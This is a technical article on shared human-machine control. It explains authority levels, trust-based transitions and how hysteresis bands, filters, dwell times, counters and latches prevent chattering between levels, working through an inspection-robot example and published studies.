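# Hysteresis and trust-based transitions between authority levels in shared human-machine control

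## Authority levels and why systems move between them

People and computers share control of many machines. A driver steers while a lane-keeping system also turns the wheel. An operator drives a robot over a radio link but lets it navigate an empty corridor by itself. A programmer lets a software agent edit files but not delete them. Each of these systems needs a limit on how much the machine may do without the human. Engineers usually define this limit with a few ordered settings, called authority levels, with higher levels giving the machine more authority.

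Many of these systems change authority level while they run. The rule for changing level often uses an estimate of trust in the machine or in the person. It often also has hysteresis, so the present level depends partly on past levels. Designers add hysteresis to stop a system from switching rapidly back and forth between two levels.

### Sharing, trading and authority

The basic vocabulary comes from undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished shared control, in which human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. Lane-keeping assistance with a motor on the steering column is shared control, because the car follows the combined force of driver and motor on the wheel. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a safe distance to the car in front, is traded control,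 because the driver hands over the speed, watches, and takes it back when necessary. The terms describe a task rather than a whole vehicle, since one driver can share the steering and trade the speed at the same time, as de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

People often confuse these terms. According to de Winter and colleagues, even specialists use "shared control" for any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a human. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 200 works, swaps the two 1978 definitions.

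Shared control needs some way to combine two inputs. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, write it as

u = λ·u_a + (1 − λ)·u_d, with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

where u_d is the driver's input, u_a is the automation's input and λ is the automation's share. Suppose the driver commands a steering angle of 2 degrees and the automation commands 10. With λ = 0.25 the wheels turn 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 degrees. (In Wang and colleagues λ is the human's share, so λ = 1 means full human control. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which convention applies.) The formula holds literally only for steer-by-wire cars, where no shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. In an ordinary car two torques meet on one shaft, and the formula is at best a loose description.

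λ measures how much each party contributes, which isn't the same as authority. Authority covers who may act, who may decide what to do, and who may overrule the other, and these permissions come apart. With a mechanical steering shaft the driver has the final say, as Marcano and colleagues note, because enough force on the wheel beats the motor. Without the shaft the automation can have the final say, even if the driver does most of the steering most of the time. A coding agent that has to wait for approval acts but does not decide. An emergency braking system does all three.

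### From ten levels to five roles

Sheridan and Verplank ranked the ways a human and a computer can share authority on a scale of ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at 3 and one at 4, but the human still chooses. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in what the human is told. The computer always reports afterwards at 7, reports only on request at 8, reports only if it decides to at 9, and ignores the human at 10. Most of the change in authority therefore happens between levels 4 and 7, as the human goes from choosing the action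 to approving it, to vetoing it, to being told about it afterwards.

The 2000 paper also split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A robot might map a building entirely by itself but leave every choice of route to its operator, and a single number can't express that difference. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. But a designer can write a rule for moving along one short ordered list more easily than for moving along four separate scales.

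*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It ranks an agent by the role that remains for its user. To show how the levels differ, it describes how one agent would handle the same request at each level, using the example of a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States.

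| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and works; the agent helps on request and may suggest searches | The user runs the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, and each takes some of the tasks | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | The user can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may have no way to take over |
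| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker, such as a login screen, or a consequential action | The user can approve or reject, and supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The approver role is close to level 5 of the older scale, and the observer role is close to its top. The newer scale adds a clear account of how the user's means of control shrink as the level rises. The user loses the ability to take over directly early on, between levels 2 and 3.

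Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy. If the same agent can run at any of five levels, its level is a setting that can change while the agent works.

### Why one level does not last a whole task

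*What to Automate* (2013) traces typical limitations of automation to designers who choose its type and level once and never change them. For example, a remotely driven robot inspecting an industrial plant almost never fails to navigate a well-lit corridor, but fails often when it enters a room full of steam, where its cameras pick up very little. Its reliability has dropped within a minute, even though nobody has changed the robot.

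The operator's awareness can also change. Someone who has watched a robot drive itself for an hour may no longer know clearly where it is or what is around it. De Winter and colleagues count this loss of situation awareness among the main pitfalls of traded control. They also cite cases in which automated driving improved awareness because motivated drivers used their spare attention to watch the road, so a designer can't assume that attention declines at a predictable rate.

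Risk varies even when the robot and operator stay the same, since an error beside a ledge has worse consequences than an error in a corridor. Some of the steering systems that Marcano and colleagues review shift authority according to the time left before a collision or before the car leaves its lane. Marcano and colleagues compare this to a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle, who keeps a hand on the bike, lets the child do most of the balancing, and takes a firmer hold when the child wobbles.

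Any fixed level is therefore wrong for part of the route. Permanent manual control leaves a good navigation system unused in the corridor, and permanent autonomy gives the robot no human help in the steam. Permanent shared control may not suit the whole route either. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated shared and traded control for cars and agreed that shared control does better in environments of medium complexity and traded control in simple ones, though this is their considered judgement and not an experimental result. If they are right, the better arrangement also changes along the route.

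Authority levels also drift without any rule governing the change. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, which documents 30 prominent agents, puts enterprise agents at levels 1 to 2 as designed and levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

One argument for keeping the authority level fixed is that people then know what the machine will do. Adding modes, or having them change automatically, makes it more likely that a person acts as if the system were in a different mode. The level should therefore change only when something important has changed.

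### Who starts a transition

The human can start a transition between authority levels. A pilot, for example, can adjust an aircraft's autopilot at any time. *What to Automate* classes this as adaptable automation, as opposed to adaptive automation, where the system adjusts the level itself. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a similar control in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user can press Shift+Tab during a session to switch modes. The mode determines which actions the agent may take without asking.

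The machine that does the task can also start a transition. Emergency braking engages without the driver's consent because waiting for it would take too long to prevent a collision.

Finally, a change of authority level can be initiated by a supervising program, separate software that monitors the machine, the human or both and does none of the task itself. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classes as dangerous. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system falls back to manual approvals, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Neither the user nor the agent requests that change. A separate supervisor is attractive because a robot with a fogged camera may misjudge its own navigation and an operator who has stopped paying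 attention is a poor judge of their own alertness, though the supervisor can also be wrong.

One party can start a transition between authority levels without having the right to complete it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls control over these transitions "invocation authority" and notes that the human, the computer, or both can hold it. When both hold it, one suggests a change and the other approves it. For example, when an automated car signals its driver to take over, the car starts the transition and the driver completes it.

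### The robot as a finite state machine

Engineers commonly describe such a system as a finite state machine, a model of a device that is always in exactly one of a limited number of states. A transition is an allowed move from one state to another, and a guard is a condition that must hold before that move can happen. At each step, the controller checks the guards on the transitions out of its current state. If one of them holds, the controller makes that move; otherwise it stays in the same state.

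The inspection robot has three states. In the manual state, the operator drives with a joystick and the robot only carries out the commands. In the shared state, the robot blends its own steering and speed commands with the operator's. In the autonomous state, the robot drives to its goal and the operator watches. A supervising program keeps a trust estimate between 0 and 1 and uses it in the guards, which are the conditions for switching between states.

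| From | To | Who starts it | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shared | Supervising program | Trust estimate high enough for shared control |
| Shared | Autonomous | Supervising program | Trust estimate high enough for autonomy |
| Autonomous | Shared | Supervising program | Trust estimate too low for autonomy |
| Shared | Manual | Supervising program | Trust estimate too low for shared control |
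| Shared or autonomous | Manual | Operator (override) | None |

The robot always passes through shared control on the way from manual to autonomous. On the way down, only the operator can skip a level. The operator's override has no guard, so that the machine cannot block it. This deliberately differs from the ladder for AI agents, where the user may lose direct takeover at level 3.

The three levels follow a standard pattern. The chapter *Telerobotics* (2016) describes a spectrum from direct manual control, through various forms of shared control, to supervisory control. *Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control* describes a robot with manual, shared and autonomous modes for tracking a target with a camera, plus a traded mode. Its shared mode differs from the one here because the human commands motion in some directions and the tracking software commands it in the others. Under stricter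 definitions of shared control, which require both parties to work on the same specific task, this is a division of labour rather than shared control.

Even the few transitions in this table can conflict. Suppose the robot is in shared control and its trust estimate becomes high enough for autonomy just as the operator triggers the override. Two transitions in opposite directions are now available, so the design has to give the override priority. At the next step the robot is in manual, but the trust estimate is still high, so the guard for returning to shared control holds and the robot takes back part of the control the operator just seized. The override therefore needs a further condition that keeps the robot in manual for a while.

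The positions of physical parts can also complicate a change in authority level. SUPERMAN, a manipulator system that T. L. Brooks developed at MIT in the late 1970s, let the operator interrupt the computer by pulling on the control arm. The system then went through a separate takeover state because the control arm and the robot arm no longer matched in position.

### Three quantities that go by the name of trust

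The table doesn't specify which of three quantities the trust estimate measures. Human trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the machine. The other two are running estimates made by the system: the operator score estimates how capable or attentive the human is, and the machine score estimates how reliable the machine currently is. Once a designer has turned any of these into a number between 0 and 1, whether from behaviour or from sensor data, they look identical in the code.

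In the robot example, the score measures the robot's reliability, so it makes sense that a higher score gives the robot more authority. The same rule would be wrong if the score measured the operator's attention. An operator who looked away would get a low score, which would lower the robot's authority level and give the operator joystick control while they were still looking away.

Among the known triggers for traded control, de Winter and colleagues list an automated vehicle that switches back to manual when it detects a distracted driver. Having to drive may bring the driver's attention back, but it also means the driver takes over while still distracted. The same reading can therefore support giving the driver more authority or less, and the designer has to choose deliberately, which is hard to do if the variable is just called "trust".

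Human trust causes a different error because people can trust a machine far more than it deserves, even though giving the machine more authority as that trust rises looks right. Marcano and colleagues report that under traded control, drivers normally overtrust the automation and fail to regain manual control after a short-notice request. Wang and colleagues list as a basic research question how to evaluate the respective trust levels among drivers and automated agents during the drive, which implies more than one trust value. If the inspection robot enters the steam with human trust at 0.9 and a machine score of 0.2, a rule that uses human trust will let it carry on alone.

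## Why one threshold oscillates and two do not

The guards in the robot's state machine require a trust estimate that is "high enough" or "too low". Suppose a single threshold defines both, so that the robot drives itself when its estimate is 0.70 or more and shares control with the operator when the estimate is lower. If the estimate settles near 0.70, small errors push it back and forth across the threshold, and the robot changes level several times a second, which engineers call chattering. An operator holding the joystick then can't tell from one moment to the next how much of the steering they control.

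The usual remedy is a second threshold. It works very well against random error but much less well when the authority level affects the estimate.

### The two-threshold rule

A household thermostat has two thresholds. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) models an air conditioner set to 20 °C that switches on when the room warms to 20.75 °C and off when it cools to 19.25 °C. Between those temperatures, it stays on or off, whichever it already was. The electronic equivalent is the Schmitt trigger, which Otto Schmitt invented in 1934. It turns a noisy voltage into a clean on/off signal.

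For authority levels, take a boundary between two neighbouring levels, with a raising threshold U and a lowering threshold D, where D is less than U. At each step the supervising program reads the trust estimate s and applies this rule:

- if the lower level is in force and s ≥ U, raise the level;
- if the higher level is in force and s ≤ D, lower it;
- otherwise, keep the present level.

The gap between D and U is the band. The inspection robot has two bands. Between manual and shared control, it raises the authority level at 0.45 and lowers it at 0.30. Between shared and autonomous control, it raises the level at 0.70 and lowers it at 0.55.

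Suppose the robot is in shared control and its estimate runs 0.60, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.54, 0.60. It moves to autonomous at 0.72, stays there through 0.66 and 0.58, drops back to shared at 0.54, and stays in shared at 0.60. The level is therefore lower at 0.60 than it was at 0.58, even though the estimate is slightly higher. This is hysteresis, and the robot only has to remember its current level to produce it. Between 0.45 and 0.55 the robot ends up in shared control whatever its history, because the two bands don't overlap. Inside a band the operator can't tell the level from the estimate alone, so the display has to show both.

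### What the band does to noise

The figures for the inspection robot here and below are calculated from assumed values, not measured. Suppose the robot's reliability is constant and the estimate of it averages exactly 0.70. The program takes ten readings a second, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.03. The errors are normally distributed and independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the next.

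With a single threshold at 0.70, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below it. Two successive readings fall on opposite sides half the time, so the level changes about five times a second. Better sensors don't help, because readings with errors a tenth of the size would still fall on either side equally often.

If the raising threshold stays at 0.70 and the lowering threshold moves down, a false lowering requires a reading that is too low by the full width of the band between them.

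| Lowering threshold | Distance from the average | Average time in autonomous before a false lowering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 standard deviations | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.64 | 2 | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.61 | 3 | 74 seconds |
| 0.58 | 4 | 53 minutes |
| 0.55 | 5 | 97 hours |

The last row comes from the normal distribution, in which a reading falls five or more standard deviations below the average about once in 3.5 million readings, or once in 97 hours at ten readings a second. Each further step of 0.03 reduces the rate of such crossings by a larger factor than the one before, so a modest band can almost eliminate chattering caused by noise.

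Nobody should promise an operator 97 hours, because that figure depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a designer has hardly any data. A camera fault that produces one very low reading an hour would make the figure irrelevant.

The calculation also depends on the errors in a robot's score being independent, which they rarely are. Glare on a lens lasts for seconds or minutes and affects every reading in that time. If the total spread really stays at 0.03, correlation doesn't cause more false lowerings. The low readings arrive in clusters, so the score crosses the threshold less often and stays below it for longer. But a designer is likely to underestimate the spread. Suppose the score also has a slow error, with a standard deviation of 0.04, that drifts over several minutes. A ten-second recording would show only the fast error and give 0.03. The true figure is √(0.03² + 0.04²)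 = 0.05, which puts the lowering threshold three standard deviations away instead of five. The score then spends about five seconds of every hour below 0.55, instead of the thousandth of a second predicted by assuming independence.

A wider band would restore the margin, but it could also keep the robot at the wrong level. If the robot's reliability really falls and its estimate settles at 0.60, the robot stays at the autonomous level indefinitely, although it could not have entered that level with that estimate. The right width therefore depends on the penalty for an unnecessary switch relative to the penalty for time spent at the wrong level, and *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives its switching conditions from penalties of this kind.

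### When the level changes the estimate

The robot's authority level often affects the estimate, though the noise calculation assumes it doesn't. In a steamy room, the robot's position errors build up while it drives alone, and its score falls. In shared control, the operator's corrections keep it on course. If the program scores the robot by how well it follows its route, the score then recovers, because it now partly measures the operator's performance.

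Suppose the estimate drifts, without noise, toward 0.50 in autonomous control and toward 0.80 in shared control. The time constant is 20 seconds, so the remaining distance to the target shrinks by about 63 percent every 20 seconds. In shared control the estimate rises until it reaches 0.70, and the robot moves to autonomous control. There the estimate falls until it reaches 0.55, and the robot moves back. Neither level can last, because each one drives the estimate to the threshold for leaving it.

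The mathematics is the same as for a thermostat. Kundu, Sinitsyn and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling and control of thermostatically controlled loads*, derive how long a cooling device spends on and off in each cycle. In general form, an estimate that starts at a and drifts toward a target T with time constant τ reaches b after

t = τ · ln[(a − T) / (b − T)]

In shared control, the estimate rises from 0.55 to 0.70 toward a target of 0.80, which takes 20 · ln(0.25/0.10) = 18 seconds. In autonomous control, it falls from 0.70 to 0.55 toward a target of 0.50, which takes 20 · ln(0.20/0.05) = 28 seconds. A full cycle takes 46 seconds, so the robot changes level about 156 times an hour even with perfect sensors, whereas the noise calculation gave one false lowering in four days.

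Hysteresis slows the switching between authority levels. With a single threshold at 0.70 and ten readings a second, the same drift would produce between six and seven changes a second. A wider band slows the cycle further, as these figures for a raising threshold of 0.70 show.

| Lowering threshold | Time in shared | Time in autonomous | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 8 seconds | 6 seconds | 14 seconds |
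| 0.55 | 18 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 0.51 | 21 seconds | 60 seconds | 81 seconds |
| 0.50 or lower | – | no limit | no cycle |

The time spent at the autonomous level grows without limit as the lowering threshold approaches 0.50. At 0.50 the estimate never reaches the threshold, so the cycle stops. As long as the drift remains, the two thresholds can end the cycle only if one of them lies at or beyond the value toward which the estimate drifts.

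Thermostats cycle forever for the same reason, and they are designed to. *Modeling Uncertainties in Aggregated Thermostatically Controlled Loads Using a State Queueing Model* notes that in properly sized equipment the temperatures at which the system would settle lie far beyond both limits. The figures for the air conditioner above imply that it would eventually cool the room to about 4 °C if it never switched off, so it easily reaches its lower limit of 19.25 °C in 20 minutes. The room then warms for 27 minutes and the cycle repeats. An air conditioner too weak for its room never reaches the lower limit and runs all day without switching, which is the behavior the designer of an authority rule wants.

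Moving either threshold far enough can stop the cycle. If the lowering threshold is below 0.50, the robot stays in autonomous mode with a score of 0.50, which the original rule counted as too low. If the raising threshold is above 0.80, the robot stays in shared control and the operator keeps working. The second choice is safer in the steam, but it also keeps the robot out of autonomous mode anywhere else that its score doesn't exceed the new threshold. Either way, the margin must also cover noise. A raising threshold of 0.81 would stop the cycle if the scores had no noise, but with the errors from the earlier calculation it would fail within a second or so. A margin of five standard deviations above 0.80 would put the threshold at 0.95.

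Real estimates may also rise and fall at different rates. The trust model in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) responds differently depending on whether performance is above or below a set value. The formula still works with a separate time constant for each half of the cycle.

All of this concerns negative feedback, in which a change of level pushes the estimate back the other way. With positive feedback, the change pushes the estimate further in the same direction. If the robot's score rose to 0.80 in autonomous and fell to 0.50 in shared control, the robot would never cycle. It would stay in whichever level it started in, so a robot in shared control could never move up to autonomous.

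Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) let an index of the operator's brain activity control the mode of a task, and ran the system under negative and then positive feedback. They judged candidate indices by how strongly each one produced stable operation under negative feedback and unstable operation under positive feedback. The best index was the power of beta waves divided by the combined power of alpha and theta waves. The test makes sense only if the mode of the task changes the operator's engagement, an effect the noise calculation leaves out.

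Oscillation can also occur when the operator and an automatic switcher can both change the authority level. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes a robot controlled this way. The switcher measured how well the human and robot were performing together and changed the level when it inferred that a change was needed. Its changes conflicted with the operator's, so the level went back and forth between autonomy and teleoperation, and operators became confused about what to do. A hysteresis band on the switcher's score can't resolve this conflict, because the operator's changes don't pass through the thresholds. The switcher has to be made to wait, such as by adding a dwell time after each override.

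### Filtering

A designer can also smooth the estimate before comparing it with any threshold, usually with a first-order filter, which moves its output a fixed fraction of the way toward each new reading. For the robot, a filter with a time constant of one second moves about a tenth of the way at each reading and cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 0.03 to about 0.007.

A filter alone doesn't stop chattering. If the estimate's average sits exactly on a single threshold, the filtered estimate still crosses it about 1.4 times a second, instead of five. A filter is more useful together with a band, because reducing the noise lets a much narrower band give the same protection. With the filter, five standard deviations span 0.035 instead of 0.15.

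A slower filter adds delay. Suppose the robot enters the steam and its readings drop at once from 0.90 to 0.20. A one-second filter takes 0.7 seconds to bring the estimate down to 0.55. A 20-second filter takes 14 seconds, during which a robot moving at half a metre a second travels seven metres by itself.

Filtering can't eliminate the 46-second cycle either, because the drift would remain. It can only keep noise from shortening the cycle, which happens when a stray reading crosses the threshold before the average does. With the noise from the earlier calculation, the full cycle would last roughly a dozen seconds, and a one-second filter would restore most of the 46 seconds.

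Filters can stop some feedback oscillations if the oscillations are fast enough. In *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015), a person and a robot arm inserted a peg into a hole together. The arm followed a fixed path to where the hole was supposed to be, and the operator corrected it using a camera. The system had no authority levels. The machine's share of control was 1 minus the estimated probability of failure, so it fell smoothly as the peg approached the surface, where an error in the hole's location would matter most. With the paper's uncertainty, a standard deviation of 10 mm, the formula gives the machine a share of 0.98 at 20 mm from the hole's expected position, 0.84 at 10 mm and 0.50 at the expected position.

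The share still chattered when the human's and machine's inputs were far apart and the distance to the expected hole was close to the standard deviation of the uncertainty. The design suggests that feedback was the cause, because the share depends on the tip's position, which in turn depends on the share. If the two inputs are 30 mm apart, a change in the share from 0.84 to 0.50 moves the commanded position by 10 mm, which changes the distance to the hole and so changes the share again. When the inputs agree, changing the share does not move the commanded position, so there is no feedback.

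Owan and colleagues passed the share through a first-order filter with a time constant of 0.08 seconds, slightly shorter than the 0.1 seconds a human neuromuscular reflex takes. The chattering disappeared when they switched the filter on 9.3 seconds into a recording. A filter this short adds almost no delay, but it would have no effect on a cycle that lasts most of a minute.

### A continuous weight instead of levels

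To avoid the trouble that switching between levels can cause, a designer might instead use a rule that continuously adjusts λ, the machine's share in the blending formula. The peg experiment showed that continuous adjustment alone does not prevent oscillation. It does smooth the changeover, and several experiments have measured by how much.

*A cascade steering shared controller with dual-level dynamic authority* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of handing over the steering during overtaking in a driving simulator. The on/off version deactivated the automation when the driver's torque on the wheel exceeded 4 newton-metres and reactivated it as the car returned to its lane. A second version added a filter with a time constant of two seconds. The continuous version used fuzzy logic, which turns verbal rules into smoothly varying numbers, to set the weight from the car's position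 in the lane, its sideways movement and the driver's torque.

The on/off versions produced the largest peaks in steering speed and sideways acceleration. The filter made the return to the lane more comfortable but didn't reduce the peaks at the first transition, when the driver was pulling out. The fuzzy version was nearly as comfortable as leaving the automation on throughout, and required less effort from the driver. Only one driver took part, with three runs in each mode, so the test demonstrates the controller more than it measures how people respond to it.

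Oscillation can also come from the hardware, as it did in the same simulator, and neither a hysteresis band nor a smoother weight addresses this. The controller had a separate setting for how stiffly the wheel resisted a driver who steered away from the automation's path. When the driver let go, any added stiffness made the wheel oscillate until Marcano and colleagues increased the damping to match.

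*Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of switching and continuous adjustment. Eight people used two robot arms with magnets to steer a 4 mm robot through a plastic model of branching blood vessels. In the switching condition, the machine's share of control was 0.7 until the robot came within 5 mm of its goal, then dropped to 0. In the continuous condition, a neural network adjusted the share for each arm based on video, the operator's grip and the distance to the vessel walls.

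| | Manual | Hard switch | Continuous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness (0 to 1) | 0.857 | 0.777 | 0.978 |
| Wall contacts per trial | 2.24 | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| Completion time | 22.5 s | 19.4 s | 13.7 s |

The hard switch gave rougher motion than no assistance, which is good evidence that an abrupt drop from 0.7 to 0 is a bad way to change authority. It isn't evidence that continuous weights are better than well-designed levels, because the switching rule used only one distance threshold, while the network had three kinds of input and could keep helping in the last 5 mm. The training also penalised abrupt changes in the share, and the system averaged overlapping predictions, so some of the smoothness came from filtering.

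*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared blended control of a telepresence robot with a system in which the robot drove itself until the user pressed a button to take over. It found similar outcomes for both, possibly because users chose when to make each switch.

A smooth weight also makes it harder to know who is in charge. At λ = 0.5, if a driver steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the automation steers 10 degrees right, the car goes straight and hits the obstacle, though either plan alone would have worked. Some permissions can't be averaged at all, such as whether a coding agent may delete a file.

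Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, tested what users understand about a control weight that varies with the machine's confidence. Their system inferred which of two objects a user was reaching for. The robot's share of control stayed at 0.4 until its confidence in the inference passed 0.6, then rose toward 0.8 as it became more confident and moved closer to the object. The paper calls the setting below that threshold "full user control", though the robot was still supplying 40 percent of the command. An operator is unlikely to judge the robot's share from the feel of a joystick more accurately than its designers described it.

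Liu and colleagues had twenty people use the system in simulation and answer two questions about it halfway through each trial. When the robot took the most direct path, participants thought it had understood them in only 38 percent of trials and identified the object it had inferred in 54 percent, barely better than guessing between two objects. The share of control had been adjusting to the robot's confidence throughout. When the robot instead exaggerated its path to make its goal obvious, both figures rose to 96 percent or more. On a physical arm, exaggerated motion reduced users' effort by 27 percent but made the task take 12 percent longer. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, and they warn that clear, forceful motion could then make the error harder to ignore.

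Their controller also gives the robot full control when the user's input falls below a small threshold. At the lowest robot share, letting go of the joystick therefore raises the weight of the robot's command from 40 percent to 100 percent in one step. This threshold has no hysteresis band, so a hand resting lightly on the stick could in principle cause the same chatter as the single threshold at 0.70.

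The micromanipulation system caps the machine's share at 0.9 so that the operator always keeps at least 10 percent, but that isn't enough to veto the machine's command. If the machine, at that cap, pushes toward a vessel wall and the operator pushes back equally hard, the combined command still goes toward the wall at 80 percent strength, unless the network reduces the machine's share in response to the operator's tighter grip. The inspection robot's override doesn't depend on software interpretation.

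The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that opaque decisions and frequent, unexplained overruling of the user can increase frustration and erode trust. A practical compromise is to keep the levels and let the weight vary only within one of them. The inspection robot could hold λ at 0 in manual and 1 in autonomous, and adjust it between 0.2 and 0.8 in shared control. The operator then tracks only three settings, each with fixed permissions, and the robot can still change its contribution gradually when both are steering. The boundaries between levels still need hysteresis bands.

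## Timers, counters and latches

A hysteresis band depends only on the value of the estimate, and it leaves two of the inspection robot's problems unsolved. In steam, the robot still switches from shared to autonomous control and back every 46 seconds. If the operator overrides a robot whose score is high, the robot takes back part of the control at the next step. Solving either problem requires another form of hysteresis, a rule that involves time, such as a minimum stay in each level or a lock that only a person can release.

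### Minimum stays and cool-downs

A dwell time is the minimum time a system must stay in a level before it may leave. Suppose the inspection robot has to spend at least 60 seconds in whichever level it enters. In the steam, its estimate crosses each threshold well before the minute is up. The robot therefore changes level once a minute, or 60 times an hour instead of 156. (As before, the robot's figures come from assumed values, not measurements.)

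The drawback is that the robot spends time at the wrong level. Its estimate takes 35 seconds of autonomous driving to fall to 0.55, and the robot then has to continue alone for another 25 seconds, even though the estimate is already too low under its own rule.

A cool-down avoids this by delaying only moves to a higher authority level. After moving down, the robot must wait 60 seconds before moving up again, but it can move down at any time. It then alternates between 60 seconds of shared control and 35 seconds of autonomous control, which gives 76 changes an hour and no time below the threshold. A cool-down after an override would also give the operator a minute of undisturbed manual control.

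Neither rule ends the cycle, because the robot tries autonomy again as soon as the timer expires. A designer can make the robot retry less often by doubling the cool-down after each failure, from one minute to two, four and then eight. If the doubling stops at eight minutes, the robot settles at about 14 changes an hour. Each attempt still tests whether the steam has cleared. The designer also has to decide when the cool-down returns to one minute, or one morning of repeated failures would lengthen it permanently.

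### Counting readings in a row

A counter makes the robot wait for several qualifying readings in a row before it changes authority level. If 10 percent of readings qualify falsely and the errors are independent, the probability that three given readings in a row all qualify falsely is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But the robot then needs at least three readings to respond to a real change.

One in a thousand sounds safer than it is, because a robot that takes ten readings a second has many chances to go wrong. If p is the probability that one reading qualifies falsely, the first false run of k readings arrives on average after (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) · p^k) readings. With p = 0.1, that gives these times:

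| Readings required in a row | Average time to a false change | Shortest delay for a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 11 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 1.9 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 19 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 5 | 3.1 hours | 0.5 seconds |
| 6 | 31 hours | 0.6 seconds |

A counter works much better with a hysteresis band. If the estimate's average is exactly at a single threshold, half of all readings qualify, and a robot that requires three in a row still changes level every 1.4 seconds on average. If the lowering threshold is instead three standard deviations below the average, a robot that acts on a single reading falsely lowers the level every 74 seconds. Requiring three in a row increases that interval to more than a year.

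The one-year figure assumes that errors are independent. Suppose glare on the lens raises the chance of a false reading from 10 percent to 80 percent when the previous reading was also false. The probability of three false readings in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, which is 64 times the 0.001 for independent errors. A longer count helps only if it lasts longer than the glare.

Long counts are slow to confirm an intermittent fault because a single contrary reading resets them. If a real fault shows up in 90 percent of readings, a count of three takes 3.7 readings on average, but a count of 20 takes 72. A designer can instead require three of the last five readings, which tolerates gaps but accepts a false pattern about nine times as often as requiring three in a row. Claude Code's auto mode handles interrupted runs by also counting all blocked actions in the session.

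### Latches

A latch keeps the authority level lowered until someone resets it, regardless of the signals. In the steam, this stops the cycling after the first drop, because the robot stays in shared control until the operator decides that conditions have improved. A latch also solves the override problem by keeping the robot in manual until the operator hands control back, much as an aircraft's autopilot or a car's cruise control stays off after the human disconnects it.

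The drawback of a latch is that the operator must reset the robot after every false lowering. One false lowering in 97 hours is a small nuisance, but with one every 4.4 seconds the operator would do little else. A latch therefore needs a band or a counter in front of it to remove most of the noise.

The designer also has to choose what a reset requires. If it requires only a button press, the operator may send the robot straight back into the same steam and repeat the cycle. Requiring a good score as well as the operator's approval makes this less likely.

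### Why switching has to be slow on average

Chattering confuses the operator and can also make a machine's motion unstable, even when each controller is stable by itself. In one example, two error signals, x and y, should both return to zero. Under controller A, x changes at the rate −x + 10y and y at the rate −100x − y. Under controller B, the rates are −x + 100y and −10x − y. Either controller alone shrinks the errors by about 63 percent a second.

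Each controller also moves the error back and forth between x and y while reducing it to zero. In a twentieth of a second, A turns an error of 1 in x into an error of 3 in y. If A runs for another twentieth of a second, the error returns to x at about 0.9. But if B takes over instead, it turns the error of 3 in y into an error of 9 in x. Switching controllers every twentieth of a second triples the error each time.

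Engineers find a safe switching speed with a stored-energy function, also called a Lyapunov function. This is a number that is zero only when the errors are zero and that shrinks while a controller runs. Each controller usually has its own function, so the value can jump at a switch. Suppose it decays at a rate λ between switches and grows by at most a factor μ at each switch. After N switches in a time t, the energy is at most

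μ^N · e^(−λt)

times its initial value. This bound shrinks toward zero if the average time between switches, t/N, stays above ln(μ)/λ. (Here λ is a rate of decay, not the machine's share of control.)

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the limit is about 2.8 seconds. If the system switches every three seconds, the bound falls to a tenth of its initial value in a minute. If it switches every two seconds, the bound grows about 100,000-fold in the same time. The bound assumes that every switch does as much harm as possible, so its growth doesn't prove that the system is unstable.

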